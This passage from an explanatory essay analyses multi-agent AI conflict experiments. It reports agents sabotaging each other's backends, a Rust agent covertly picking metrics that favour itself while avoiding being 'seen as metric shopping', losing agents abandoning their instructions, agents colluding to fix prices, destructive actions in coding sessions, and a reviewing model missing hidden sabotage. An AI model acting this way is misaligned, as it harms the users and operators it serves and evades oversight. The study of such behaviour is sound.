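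An agent that stops attacking while the others continue gets nothing, so it has a reason to stop only if they stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, this motive is called fear. An agent's offer to stop is more credible if it removes its sabotage scripts, because a script left running would continue the attack after the agent had agreed to stop.

An agent can also ask a human for help. The human can change the instructions, which the agents cannot do by fighting. If an agent values reporting the conflict and waiting at more than 0.2, it should prefer that to a fight. It may also expect someone to inspect the damage, which would lower the payoff from further attacks.

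In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead agreed to hold a contest. They compared how well the application performed in each language and kept the version that performed best. A contest always leaves one working backend, so if all three agents are equally likely to win, it is worth about 0.33 to each. An agent with more than a 20% chance of winning does better in a contest than by fighting, even if the contest is unfair.

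That leaves room for manipulation. In one run, the agent working in the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. Its reasoning included a warning not to be "seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost, conceded and abandoned their instructions.

The contest served as an ownership convention by giving the agents a rule for who should give way. These payoffs explain why an agent would enter the contest but not why it would accept defeat. A loser that cared only about its own instruction would get 0 by conceding and 0.2 by returning to the fight. The losers probably also cared about something else, such as keeping the agreement or leaving a working system. An agent trained only to collect its own apples would have no such reason to stop.

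Agreement between agents can also come at other people's expense. The losers of the contest abandoned their instructions under a procedure the agents had negotiated themselves. In a separate pricing game, Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell a product they all bought at the same wholesale price. Those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents matched one another's prices even without direct communication. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), calls this a difficult balance because training that makes agents more willing to cooperate could also make them more willing to collude.

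### Does a more capable model make peace more often?

Anthropic thinks prosociality, here meaning the tendency to resolve conflicts in ways others can accept, varies separately from other capabilities. Its main evidence is that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. A model that is better at carrying out its plans can use force sooner, and may be no better at coordinating.

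In these runs, Mythos 5 reached far more truces than the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models differ in both capability and how Anthropic trained them, so either difference could explain the trend.

Other tests in the system card support Anthropic's view better. In one, the company took coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and let different models continue alone. Mythos 5, which had ended nearly all its turf wars in a truce, acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to affect more. Such behaviour was still rare, at 1–2% of sessions.

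The company Andon Labs found a similar mixture in a simulated vending-machine market. It told the agents that only the most profitable would continue operating after a year. Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. It also planned to make a competitor a dependent customer so it could control the competitor's prices. Andon Labs had seen similar traits in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but not in Opus 4.8.

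Training is a more likely cause of this behaviour than capability alone. The behaviour appeared in Opus 4.7, disappeared in Opus 4.8 and partly returned in Fable 5, which would be odd if only capability mattered. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the earlier misconduct to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and that the misconduct disappeared when the company left this training out for Opus 4.8.

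Some skills probably help agents make peace. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent that can infer a rival's instructions may be able to negotiate, whereas greater skill at controlling a computer improves its chance of winning by force. A model can improve at both skills, which would fit the Mythos runs that began with a lockout and ended in a truce.

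### Conflicting orders, confusion and one developer's models

Neither case cleanly shows agents attacking because a resource was scarce. The backend agents had incompatible orders, and a faster machine or a higher request limit would not have helped them. The mathematics agents had compatible tasks and a real shared limit, but some did not understand their situation. Pasichnyk varied the supply of a resource in a simulated world, but Anthropic did not do this in either case, so its results cannot show whether agents attack more as a resource runs short.

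Confusion contributed to both conflicts. The backend agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, and recognising the mistake helped some of them stop, even though their instructions still conflicted. We can therefore learn less from these cases about deliberate competition, but they still matter in practice because agents on shared computers will often have incomplete information about one another. Anderson suggests that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller mistakes could set off conflicts, even between agents meant to cooperate.

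Both cases also involve only Anthropic's models. A user has reported that an agent cancelled rivals' jobs on shared GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, but this is a single anecdote. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from simulated tests of 13 models from eight developers. One group of tests, called "malicious competition", gave each model 100 cases in which it could undermine other agents to gain an advantage over them. Three more groups covered other kinds of misconduct.

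GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely in the tests, while the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. This agrees with Anthropic's view that capability does not determine how a model treats others. But capability and behavior were not entirely independent, since versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reasoned before answering were more capable than those that didn't and also showed stronger motives that conflicted with what people intended.

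Huang and colleagues counted a failure only if the model completed the harmful act and another model, GPT-4.1, missed it when reviewing the record. These failure rates therefore do not directly measure how often models attack. A model that openly sabotaged its rivals could have a lower failure rate than one that attacked less often but hid its attacks better.
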